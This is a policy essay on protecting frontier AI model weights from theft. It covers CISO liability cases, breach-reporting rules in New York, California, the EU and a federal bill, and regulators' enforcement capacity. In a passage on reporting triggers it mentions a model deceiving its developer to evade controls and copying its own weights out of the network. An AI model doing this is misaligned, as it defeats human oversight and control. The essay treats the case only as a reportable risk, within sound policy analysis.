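The best-known criminal case against a security chief was about covering up a breach. In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, tried to conceal the theft while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security. A federal jury convicted him on two charges, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

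On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to find a link, or "nexus", between his conduct and the Commission's proceeding. He also argued that if the crime was withholding information, prosecutors had to prove he had a duty to disclose it. The appeals court rejected his challenges in March 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction*, 2025) and refused to rehear the case that November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 29 June 2026 without giving reasons (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026), so the conviction stands.

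The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further in October 2023, when it sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, for fraud over what they had told investors about the company's security. It was the SEC's first formal action against a CISO, according to Alston & Bird. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. The surviving claims concerned a "Security Statement" that Brown allegedly promoted even though he knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was misleading. The judge also rejected the SEC's argument that the legal requirement for internal accounting controls covers cybersecurity, according to Mondaq.

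The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement. But on 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the case "in the exercise of its discretion", adding that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). Freshfields reports that SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees. Brown had been a defendant for two years, and no court ever decided whether he had misled anyone.

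Neither case made a CISO liable simply for suffering a breach. Sullivan's crime was concealment, and the SEC's surviving claims were about public statements. The cases therefore give CISOs a good reason not to lie to outsiders, but they don't directly reward better security.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime comes closer to punishing poor management. Since 2016 British banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can penalise a manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that a key supplier was ready for a 2018 computer migration. The migration left many customers unable to use their accounts.

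The Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, and most of the firms it surveyed said individuals behaved better because of it. This is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work. The regime also began for all banks at once, so there is no good comparison group. The regime's most useful feature for AI is the test of reasonable steps, which lets a manager avoid a penalty even if the outcome is bad.

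### Would liability make CISOs more candid?

Nobody seems to have measured whether liability changes what CISOs tell their boards. Industry leaders feared that the SEC's lawsuit against Brown would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage CISOs from documenting vulnerabilities, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. A survey showing that CISOs worry about liability wouldn't settle the question, because a worried CISO might write down more, to prove that he had warned people, or less, to avoid leaving evidence.

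The closest evidence comes from accounting, where Rice, Weber and Wu found that managers who had disclosed weaknesses were more likely to lose their jobs. This suggests that it is reasonable to fear being candid. A CISO is in a similar position, since a memo about an unfixed flaw proves that the company knew about it. Such fear could seriously weaken the protection of weights, because a developer's staff can't fix a route to the weights if the one person who understands it describes it only vaguely.

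### A dispute over access to the weights

Suppose 400 researchers at a frontier developer can copy the weights of its newest model. The CISO wants to cut this to 20 and have everyone else work through software that restricts copying. The change would delay a training run by six days at $5 million a day, or $30 million in total. The CISO thinks it would reduce the chance of a theft that year from 10% to 7%. (All these numbers are invented.)

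If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the change is worth $15 million to the developer (0.03 × $500 million), and refusing it makes commercial sense. But if a theft would also do $5 billion of harm to other people, the change is worth $165 million in total, and the developer ought to make it.

A CISO without authority over access to the weights would recommend cutting it, and the head of research would refuse. With that authority, the CISO could cut access unless the chief executive overruled the decision. Researchers would then have to argue for each exception, which is a big improvement even if the chief executive sometimes sides with them. Some right of appeal is sensible because the CISO might cut too much, since nobody blames a security chief for slow research.

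A duty to tell the board would help if the head of research had hidden the problem or underestimated it. It would help less here, because directors who compared $15 million with $30 million could understand the risk and still refuse. The Department has pointed out that directors generally can't consciously ignore red flags, but directors who discuss a risk and decide to accept it haven't ignored it.

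Personal liability would do the least. Suppose the CISO faces a $1 million fine if a theft comes to light, and half of all thefts do. Winning the argument would reduce the CISO's expected fine by 0.03 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $15,000, which is a weak reason to fight the head of research. The CISO can't order the change anyway, so a sensible one would write a careful memo and not press further.

Fining the company after a theft wouldn't work well either. The expected fine after a theft would have to be $500 million for the developer to prefer the access limit. If only half of thefts are discovered, the actual fine would have to be $1 billion, a thousand times New York's maximum for a first violation. It would be much easier to require the access limit directly and penalise a developer that didn't have it.

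### When a state breaks in despite good practice

Blaming someone for a breach makes sense when good security would probably have prevented it. Suppose half of all developers have good security and half have poor security. If a criminal gang would succeed against 5% of those with good security and 40% of those with poor security, then 89% (0.40/0.45) of its victims have poor security. If a leading intelligence service would succeed against 60% and 90% respectively, only 60% (0.90/1.50) of its victims have poor security, barely more than the 50% we would expect if victims were chosen at random.

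The percentages are also invented, but they fit RAND's caution about whether even SL5 would stop a leading state's top-priority operations. For a regulator, a theft by such an attacker is therefore weak evidence that the CISO did a bad job.

Punishing the CISO for a known theft would also discourage detection. A CISO who searches hard for intruders is more likely to find them, while a CISO who never looks can keep reporting that nothing has happened. A regulator would do better to ask whether the CISO told the board about known weaknesses and maintained the protections the developer had promised. It can check both regardless of who the thief was or whether a theft took place.

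### Alternatives to blaming the CISO

**Authority to stop work.** A developer could let its CISO halt a training run or delay a deployment on security grounds. Halting a run leaves the partly trained weights on the developer's machines. The power to freeze access and block transfers would protect them more directly and cost less. Delaying a deployment is more useful than halting a run, since a launch usually puts copies of the weights on more machines.

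A CISO might not use a power that costs the company $5 million a day, or the chief executive might appoint someone who never uses it. It would help a little to require the board's approval to dismiss the CISO, and to let the chief executive overrule the CISO only in writing, with a copy to the board. False alarms would be expensive, but the chief executive could end them quickly with a written override.

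It is fairer to hold the chief executive liable than the security chief, because the chief executive can resolve disputes between research and security. The banks' trade associations argued that chief executives shouldn't have to sign the annual certification because they often delegate cybersecurity. That argument is reasonable for technical details at a bank, but weak for an AI developer, whose weights are its most valuable asset.

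Holding a chief executive liable for any theft would be as unfair as holding a CISO liable. A narrower rule could penalise a chief executive who overruled a documented security warning without a reasonable basis. Companies often pay their executives' penalties or insure against them, so the rule would have to forbid both. The rule might also lead chief executives to avoid receiving warnings in writing, which is another reason to let the CISO take concerns directly to the board.

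The Department refused to add a safe harbour to Part 500, but a law on weights could include one for developers and executives who met a set standard before a theft. Ohio already gives companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme follows a recognised framework. A safe harbour for weights would make it less risky to be candid and give developers a reason to pay for an audit.

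The difficulty with a safe harbour for weights is choosing the standard. The safe harbour would probably become a mandate in practice, like the encryption exemption that Thaw studied, so developers would do what it required and have less reason to go further. If lawmakers set the standard at SL2, the safe harbour would protect developers that had made no serious attempt to prevent theft by a state. SL3 is a more sensible starting point, provided that outside experts test compliance and the protection expires unless lawmakers renew the standard. The safe harbour shouldn't cover anyone who conceals a theft.

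New York could add whistleblower protection like California's, so that a CISO who is overruled inside the company can safely report the concern to a regulator. This would cost little and could reveal problems that a developer's published framework leaves out.

Whistleblower protection can fail in practice. Karl Hansen, a former Tesla security employee, said the company had fired him for reporting misconduct to management and the SEC. According to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Skip Ex-Worker Whistleblower Claim Against Tesla, Musk* (2025), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of his retaliation claims because arbitration had already resolved the underlying issues, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. A law for AI developers could let employees take retaliation claims to court even if their contracts require arbitration. It would also need a secure way to receive reports,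 since some would describe how to steal the weights.

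## Would mandatory breach reporting help when the thief is a state?

Mandatory reporting would help, though mostly developers other than the one whose weights were stolen. A report filed within 72 hours can't recover the weights, but it could let a regulator warn a second developer before the same intelligence service reaches it, and give the government time to prepare for a rival that has the model. New York's law on frontier developers will rarely produce such a report, because since the 2026 amendment it has required developers to report a theft of weights only if the theft causes death or injury.

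### What financial firms have to report

Under section 500.17(a), a covered entity must notify the Department "as promptly as possible", and at most 72 hours after determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred. The incident can be at the firm itself, an affiliate or a supplier. Small firms with the limited exemption have to report too. NYDFS counts an event as an incident in any of these cases:

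- It affects the firm, and the firm has to tell another authority about it.
- It is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the firm's normal operations.
- It puts ransomware into a material part of the firm's systems.

The 72-hour clock starts when the firm determines that an incident has occurred, so Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally* advises firms to record when they made that determination. Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises an alarm on a Monday. On Thursday the staff confirm that there is an intruder, and the following Tuesday they find that he read customer records, a breach the bank has to report under state law. The bank could argue that the clock started on that Tuesday, eight days after the alarm. The Department could reply that the bank should have investigated faster, but Part 500 sets no deadline for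 finishing an investigation.

The first notice doesn't have to be complete, but the firm must then answer the Department's questions and keep it informed of material changes and new information.

A firm that pays a ransom has 24 hours to tell the Department. Within 30 days it must explain why the payment was necessary, what alternatives it considered, and how it checked that the payment was legal, including under federal sanctions rules. Spies seldom ask for money, so this rule would reveal little about thefts by states. It would be more useful if a criminal gang stole a model's weights and demanded payment not to publish them, because officials would learn of the theft within a day of the payment.

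The definition of an incident may not cover the theft of weights. When a spy quietly copies a file that contains no personal data, nothing stops working, and the firm may have no other authority to notify. The firm could argue that it has nothing to report, unless the theft itself would harm its operations. New York would therefore have to name the theft of weights as a reportable incident, not just extend section 500.17(a) to AI developers.

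### How two reports became a warning to everyone

The Department made its best use of breach reports in early 2021. In late December 2020 and early January, two car insurers reported attempts to steal personal data through their instant-quote websites. A visitor who entered a real person's name, address and date of birth got a price and that person's partly hidden driver's licence number. The attackers recovered the full number and abandoned the quote.

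The Department alerted roughly a dozen other firms with similar websites, and six of them found that attackers had targeted them too. On 16 February it warned every firm it regulates (Arnold & Porter, *NYDFS Warns of Growing Cyber Campaign to Steal NPI*, 2021).

A second letter on 30 March described two more methods. Attackers were using web-debugging tools to read licence numbers in transit from a data supplier to the insurer, and trying stolen passwords on insurance agents' accounts. The Department advised firms to stop displaying such data, even partly hidden, according to Orrick's *NYDFS updates cybersecurity fraud alert* (2021).

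The six additional victims are good evidence that reporting works in these conditions, since they apparently came forward only after the Department told them what to look for. But nobody has measured how many thefts the letters prevented, and the general warning came six or seven weeks after the first reports. Speed also matters, because a late report from one of the first victims would have delayed the warning for all the rest. Two of the eight insurers that later settled with the Department had reported late.

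As with the insurers, a method that works against one frontier developer may well work against another, because they rent similar data centres, use many of the same chips and depend on much of the same software. Suppose an intelligence service attacks six developers in the same way and each has a 15% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. If that developer tells no one, each of the others still has only its own 15% chance. The 62% is optimistic because it assumes that the six chances are independent, and a trick that fools one security team will tend to fool another.

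The comparison is also weaker because the insurers could see the attacks in their website records once they knew what to look for, whereas a state would try to leave no such obvious traces.

### Does telling the public work?

Firms must notify the Department, a regulator that can act on the notice. State breach notification laws mainly require a firm to tell the people whose data it lost. In theory, those people will take their business elsewhere or sue, and firms will improve their security to avoid that, but the evidence for this theory is mixed at best.

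*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, by Vaaler and Greenwood, compared states before and after they passed such laws, using breaches from 2005 to 2019. The number of breaches didn't detectably change, and neither did the number of stolen records, even in states that let victims sue. These results are fairly imprecise, although Vaaler and Greenwood call them precisely estimated. The 95% confidence interval for the number of breaches, calculated from their standard error, runs from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. For stolen records, it runs from a fall of about 70% to a more than fourfold rise. The laws also made breaches easier to count, since 14 states published breach notices during the period. Better counting could hide a real fall in breaches, although the study adjusts for changes that affected all states in a given year.

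Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers punish a firm for a breach. In September 2014 the public learned that hackers had stolen 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. The study followed debit-card sales for 20 weeks at 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles and 114 that didn't, on the theory that angry customers could more easily leave the first group. It found no difference in sales, though the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a fall of a tenth. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would miss any loss that hit both groups equally.

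Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) report a more encouraging result in *Fool Me Twice?*, which followed 4,622 organisations that had already had one breach. Organisations had up to 50% fewer repeat breaches where state law let victims sue, but requiring them to notify the state's attorney general had no detectable effect. The 50% figure needs caution because it is relative to a baseline of 0.108 breaches a year for an organisation under none of the policies studied, while the average in the data was only 0.036. The estimated effect also shrank by more than a quarter when Buckman and colleagues allowed for a general trend over time.

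The three studies are reasonably consistent if firms respond to the cost of a breach rather than to the notice itself. In that case, a public notification law would probably do less to protect weights than card numbers, because a chatbot's customers lose nothing when a spy copies the weights and so have little reason to leave or sue. Immediate publicity would also alert the thief that the developer had detected the theft. The case for reporting the theft of weights therefore depends on what officials and other developers can do with the information.

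### When is a stolen model reportable?

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a fairly wide definition of a reportable incident. A large developer would have had to report the theft, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them. Reporting was required only if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm had yet occurred (quoted in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes that an AI model commits with little human involvement.

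The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's. A theft of weights is now a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The California definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets the same condition for unauthorised access to the weights, changes to them, and "exfiltration", meaning copying them out.

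Under that condition, a developer has no duty to report until somebody is injured and the developer can connect the injury to its own stolen model. An intelligence service will not reveal which model it used. If a thief used the model to steal $500 million and injured nobody, the developer would not have to report the breach, because financial losses count only under a separate heading for catastrophic harm, which starts at $1 billion.

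The emergency rule is circular for the same reason. A developer must tell law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone, so the duty can't apply before the first injury, when a warning would help most.

The laws are stricter about a model that misbehaves. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. A developer could therefore have to report a model that tricked it and copied its own weights out of the network, but would not have to report a spy who copied the same weights.

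In one respect the amendment widened the duty. It now covers all frontier developers, including those below the $500 million revenue line.

Representative Jay Obernolte's federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 22 July, would remove the condition. Its definition copies California's wording almost exactly but leaves out the words about death or injury, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be reportable.

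The bill, by contrast, may cover too much. Read literally, it would include an engineer who opened the wrong folder and closed it again. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* describes a similar complaint about a broader federal rule, which companies feared would flood the government with reports of minor incidents. A sensible compromise would require a report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an unauthorised person could have copied a substantial part of the weights. This would exclude the engineer's mistake without requiring proof of theft.

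That broader rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) and isn't in force yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its October 2025 legal deadline to finish the rule. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* explains that the draft final text was not public in October and that the range of companies it covers was among the open issues. Frontier developers can't yet tell whether they will have to comply.

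Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice must report serious cybersecurity breaches, which explicitly include the exfiltration of weights, within five days. They must report even if they only reasonably suspect a breach.

| Rule | When a theft of weights is reportable | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAISE Act as first passed | It shows an increased risk of critical harm | Learning of the incident, or a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division |
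| RAISE Act as amended | It results in death or bodily injury | A determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| California SB 53 | It results in death or bodily injury | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| FRONTIER bill | Always | A reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| EU code | It is a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness | 5 days | European AI Office |
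| Part 500 (covered entities only) | Another authority must hear of it, or it threatens operations | A determination | 72 hours | The Department |
| CIRCIA (pending) | Depends on the final text | A reasonable belief | 72 hours | CISA |

"Reasonable belief" is a better trigger for reporting espionage than "determination". A ransomware victim knows within hours what has happened, but a victim of spying may never be certain, and may therefore never have to report under a rule that requires certainty.

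### A theft discovered seven months late

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording of a reporting rule matters. Between 3 and 12 March 2027, a foreign intelligence service uses a researcher's account to copy two terabytes of weights from a developer's research server. The copying takes nine days because the service limits the transfer to about 2.5 megabytes a second, slow enough to blend in with ordinary traffic.

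On 20 October an engineer retiring the server finds a program that nobody recognises. By 27 October outside investigators have concluded that the program gave an intruder access to the weights. Monthly totals show that about two terabytes more than usual left the network in March. But the developer deletes its detailed logs after six months, so nobody can prove what the data was or where it went.

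In February 2028 an attack shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Investigators suspect that an AI model wrote the malicious code, but they can't tell which one.

| Rule | Would the developer have to report? |
| --- | --- |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Probably, by 30 October 2027, if the model was capable enough for the theft to increase the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as amended | Not in 2027. In 2028 only if it had reason to believe that the stolen copy contributed to the patient's death |
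| California SB 53 | The same, but with 15 days to do it |
| FRONTIER bill, if enacted | Yes, by 30 October 2027, because unauthorised access is enough |
| EU code, for a developer that signed it | Yes, by 1 November 2027, because it has good reason to suspect a theft |
| Part 500, if it applied | Probably not, unless the server also held personal data |
| CIRCIA | Possibly, by 30 October 2027, if the final rule covers the developer and this kind of incident |

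Under the two state laws as they stand, the developer could have good evidence that a foreign government had stolen its most valuable model and never have to tell anyone. It might report the theft anyway, but its lawyers would probably point out that a voluntary report could attract lawsuits and an investigation.

A report in October would come too late to stop the theft, but other developers could search their own servers for the same program. Intelligence agencies might recognise the program and know from other sources what its owners had taken. If the model was good at finding software flaws, the developer and the government could use their own copy to look for the flaws the thief was likely to find, and repair the most dangerous first.

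Part 500 already partly addresses a separate problem, the developer's deleted logs. Section 500.6 requires firms to maintain certain security records and keep them for at least three years. A similar rule for systems that hold weights would cost little by a frontier developer's standards. With three years of logs, the developer in this example could probably have said where the two terabytes went.

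### What AI developers have disclosed so far

Developers have not always disclosed breaches voluntarily, which gives some reason to require it by law. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

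They may have been right about the hacker, but a company can't easily rule out a foreign government on its own. The FBI could have compared the traces with those from other cases. The current state laws would not have required a report, since the hacker took no weights and injured nobody, and neither would the FRONTIER bill, because its theft clause covers only weights. None of the three would require a company to report that a spy had stolen the training methods for its next model.

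Microsoft, which trains AI models and hosts those of other developers, took about six months to correct its public account of a state attack. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials. The State Department noticed the intrusion first and told Microsoft. That September Microsoft published an account of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It later found that it had no evidence for this account. It admitted this in November to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel investigating the intrusion, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024.

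The developer in the invented example would be in roughly this position, with a serious theft and no proof of how it happened. A first report to a regulator will often be wrong, so a duty to correct it matters nearly as much as the deadline. Part 500 includes that duty, but under the amended RAISE Act a developer that learns more can choose whether to file an amended report.

These two cases became public in the end, so they can't tell us how many others stayed secret.

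### If the developer never notices

A developer can't report a theft it doesn't know about, which is the strongest reason to doubt that reporting would help. Overall figures understate how long spies go undetected. The security company Mandiant found that the intruders it investigated in 2024 had been inside for a median of 11 days before their victims found out, but that median includes ransomware gangs, which announce themselves. In September 2025 Google, which owns Mandiant, described a group linked to China that had stayed in its victims' systems for an average of 393 days. The victims included technology companies and law firms. In many cases the logs that might have shown how the group got in no longer existed.

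Even these figures leave out the intrusions that nobody ever found, so a reporting law can't be the main protection for weights.

Still, one discovery can expose a whole campaign. FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools, and most of the other victims learned about the campaign because FireEye disclosed it.

Mandiant also reported that 57% of the organisations it dealt with in 2024 first learned of the intrusion from someone outside. For AI developers, a government agency will often have the best outside information about a state attacker. Reporting would therefore work better if it went both ways, with agencies promptly telling developers what they see. Some of that information is classified, so each developer would need a few staff with security clearances to receive it.

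A badly designed law could even reduce detection, because penalties can discourage firms from looking for intrusions or reporting them, as they can with CISOs. Vaaler and Greenwood cite theoretical work by Laube and Böhme, who concluded that mandatory reporting is unlikely to cut breaches substantially because the right audits and penalties are hard to design and carry out.

### Near misses and safe channels

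Developers will have many more near misses than known thefts, and they lose less by admitting a near miss. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, in which pilots and air traffic controllers describe mistakes that could have caused an accident. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

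A reporting rule for weights might cover a forgotten copy on an unguarded server, an unexplained transfer out of a network that holds weights, or a recruiter who offered an engineer money for access. Part 500's definition of a "cybersecurity event" could serve as a starting point. It includes any attempt to gain unauthorised access, "successful or unsuccessful". On its own that is far too broad, because every phishing email would count. Limiting it to attempts on systems that hold weights, or on the people who run them, would reduce the reports to a number that officials could read.

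Leniency is easier to justify for near misses than for thefts, since nobody has lost anything in a near miss. The Department was right to worry that firms would file admissions just to avoid enforcement. A regulator could deal with this by protecting only prompt reports of problems that the developer then fixes.

Like acknowledgments of noncompliance, these reports would be worth stealing, and a thief who read one would also learn that the developer had noticed the theft. The FRONTIER bill would require a confidential channel and limit access to staff who need to know, but it would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive the reports, which would give a spy more places to look. A developer that suspects a government of the theft should assume that the intruder can read its email, so it would be safer to give the first notice in person or by telephone, with no technical detail,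 and let officials read the rest at the developer's offices.

Officials would then need to pass on the useful part of the report quickly, as the Department did in 2021. To search for an intruder, other developers need a description of the malicious program and the addresses it contacts. They don't need to know which developer found it, although they might guess because there are so few.

Companies can also share such information directly with each other. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Voluntary sharing is faster than reporting through a regulator, but companies can leave out embarrassing details.

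The legal basis for sharing is uncertain. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they exchange data about attacks with one another or with the government. The law was due to expire in December 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups urged Congress to renew it, and that the leading associations of infrastructure operators wanted ten more years. If the law lapses, a developer that finds a foreign intelligence service in its network will have to ask its lawyers whether it can safely warn its competitors, and that delay would give the spies more time to act.

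## Who could write and enforce such rules?

Congress is better placed than New York to write security rules for model weights, because the federal government also runs the agencies that track foreign spies. But Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, so the work falls to the states for now. New York's Department of Financial Services has years of practice at enforcing security rules, but its AI office, DIGIT, has very few staff and no express right to inspect a developer. A leading developer also earns enough in minutes to cover the state's maximum fine.

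### What carries over from finance

Licensing gives the Department much of its power over banks and insurers. Carnival and Genesis both gave up New York licences when they settled. DIGIT registers developers but does not license them, so it lacks this source of power.

The legislature could make a security standard a condition of offering a model in New York, but the threat to enforce it would be less believable than in insurance. Few New Yorkers notice when a cruise line stops selling insurance, but banning a leading AI model would disrupt many businesses, including banks the Department supervises.

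Routine examinations would be even more valuable for AI than for banking. The Department's examiners found breaches that Residential Mortgage Services and Rocket had not reported, and a theft of weights is less likely to be discovered without an examination. But a developer's data centres may be in other states, so the law would have to require developers to give New York's inspectors access as a condition of registering.

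The Department also learns from overseeing many firms. It has settled with 32 of its more than 3,000 firms since March 2021, or about one firm in 540 each year. At that rate, six frontier developers would produce one settlement roughly every 90 years. The real rate would be higher, since developers attract more capable thieves, but a regulator still couldn't learn from settlements which mistakes are most common. It would have to rely on near misses, test attacks and intrusions at other technology companies.

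With so few developers, a regulator could supervise each one closely. A team of 12 could assign two specialists to each of six developers. The specialists would know the network designs and could ask why a new copy of the weights had appeared. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. Inspectors who spend years with one company may begin to see things its way or hope for a job there. They would also become targets for spies. The regulator would therefore have to vet them and rotate them between companies.

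### DIGIT's staff and budget

Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026. Spangler reported that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, would be deputy director. Besides handling registrations and incident reports, the office must receive quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, publish a yearly report on frontier model safety, and recommend changes to the law. Its budget and planned size do not seem to be public.

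A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that mostly receives documents, but judging whether a hardware limit on outgoing data works takes engineers who have built or attacked such systems. The Department's bank examiners could probably check the basics, such as MFA and access reviews, but few will have seen anything like an SL4 network.

Registered developers have to cover the office's costs, so funding needn't be an obstacle. If DIGIT hired 20 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, it would spend $10 million a year, which a leading developer now takes in as revenue in less than an hour and a half. Recruiting the specialists would be harder, since the people best qualified to inspect a frontier developer can usually earn more by working for one.

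### Do the fines deter?

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. That is about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. The table compares several penalties, using four times the third-quarter figure, or $68 billion, as annual revenue.

| Penalty | Amount | Time in which Anthropic earns it |
| --- | --- | --- |
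| New York's maximum, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's maximum, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER bill's maximum for a violation lasting a year | $365 million | 2 days |
| EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover | $2.0 billion | 11 days |
| The same share of revenue as Order Express paid (at least 3.3%) | $2.3 billion | 12 days |

Suppose a developer could save $20 million a year by leaving out a control it had promised, and expects a 25% chance that the state will find out. If a court treated the lapse as one violation, the maximum fine in New York would be $1 million and the expected fine $250,000, so breaking the promise would pay. Better inspections alone wouldn't change that, because even if the state were sure to find out, the fine would be far below $20 million. The FRONTIER bill has the same $1 million maximum but counts each day as a separate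 violation. Its expected fine for a full year would be up to $91 million, enough to make the control worth keeping. New York could therefore strengthen its law considerably by adding one sentence about how to count violations.

Other sanctions may work better than fines. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), the RAND report on lessons from other industries, lists corrective action plans, suspension of operations and public disclosure of noncompliance. A full suspension would cost Anthropic about $185 million a day in revenue, but officials would hesitate to order one because it would also hurt customers. A narrower order could forbid a developer from copying its weights to any new site until it had fixed a specific security gap. This would slow the company's growth, which would press it to fix the gap, and would also keep the weights in fewer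 places.

Public disclosure may influence corporate customers more than ordinary ones, who barely reacted to Home Depot's breach. Part 500 already requires banks to vet their suppliers, and a bank would have to explain why it had chosen an AI developer that had just failed a security review. The Department could encourage this scrutiny with a guidance letter. But its authority over suppliers concerns the bank's data, and a developer might protect that data well while leaving its own weights exposed.

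### What a state cannot supply

New York can require a developer to run an insider-threat programme, but it can't tell the developer which employee a foreign intelligence agency has approached. Suppose an engineer receives a consulting offer from an intelligence agency's front company. The FBI might recognise the company from an earlier case. DIGIT would have no reason to recognise it, and if the FBI's information is classified, DIGIT's staff couldn't receive it without security clearances.

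The same problem affects hiring, since a developer that vets its own staff can't search intelligence files. Mitch and colleagues recommend giving developers more access to the government's vetting programmes and penetration testers. The testers would be especially useful because they may know methods that commercial testers have never seen.

The federal government's AI Action Plan calls for a centre that would connect the Commerce Department's AI standards office with the White House's cyber office (ML Strategies, 2026). The centre's stated purpose is to share AI-related threat intelligence among critical infrastructure sectors. That could help a power company facing AI-assisted hackers, but an AI developer also needs intelligence about spies who want its model weights.

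States can share with one another what developers tell them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states without their own AI office. But sharing reports on weight security would also give spies more places to look, so on that subject New York should share only warnings about attackers' methods.

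### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues drew on seven American compliance regimes and expert interviews to propose four ways of governing AI security. The ratings in the table are theirs.

| Approach | Who would run it | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | All developers of high-risk models must meet standards, with inspections and government penetration tests | High | High | High |
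| Authorisation for federal use | The agency that manages federal purchasing | Developers must meet standards to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Members agree to binding standards and outside audits | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Government and developers together | Officials share intelligence, testers and vetting; developers choose their own controls | Low | Low | Low |

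The ratings are plausible, but they are expert judgements, since nobody has tried any of these regimes on AI developers. The choice between them matters less than it appears to, because a government could combine the fourth approach with any of the others. A developer under strict standards would still need the warnings and the vetting.

Only the first approach explicitly requires protection against nation-states, but it needs an act of Congress. The White House could start the second through its purchasing rules. That would be easier than passing a law, but purchasing rules are also easier to stop, as the Pentagon showed when it suspended the second phase of CMMC.

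None of the four approaches puts a state in charge. New York could imitate the first by passing its own standards and inspecting developers, but it would have to rely on the federal government for intelligence, vetting and testers.

### The FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is fairly close to RAND's first approach. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer most of it. Like the state laws, the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework would have to explain how the developer secures "nonpublic model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers. "Nonpublic" is a clear improvement on the state laws' "unreleased" because it plainly includes the copies that serve paying customers.

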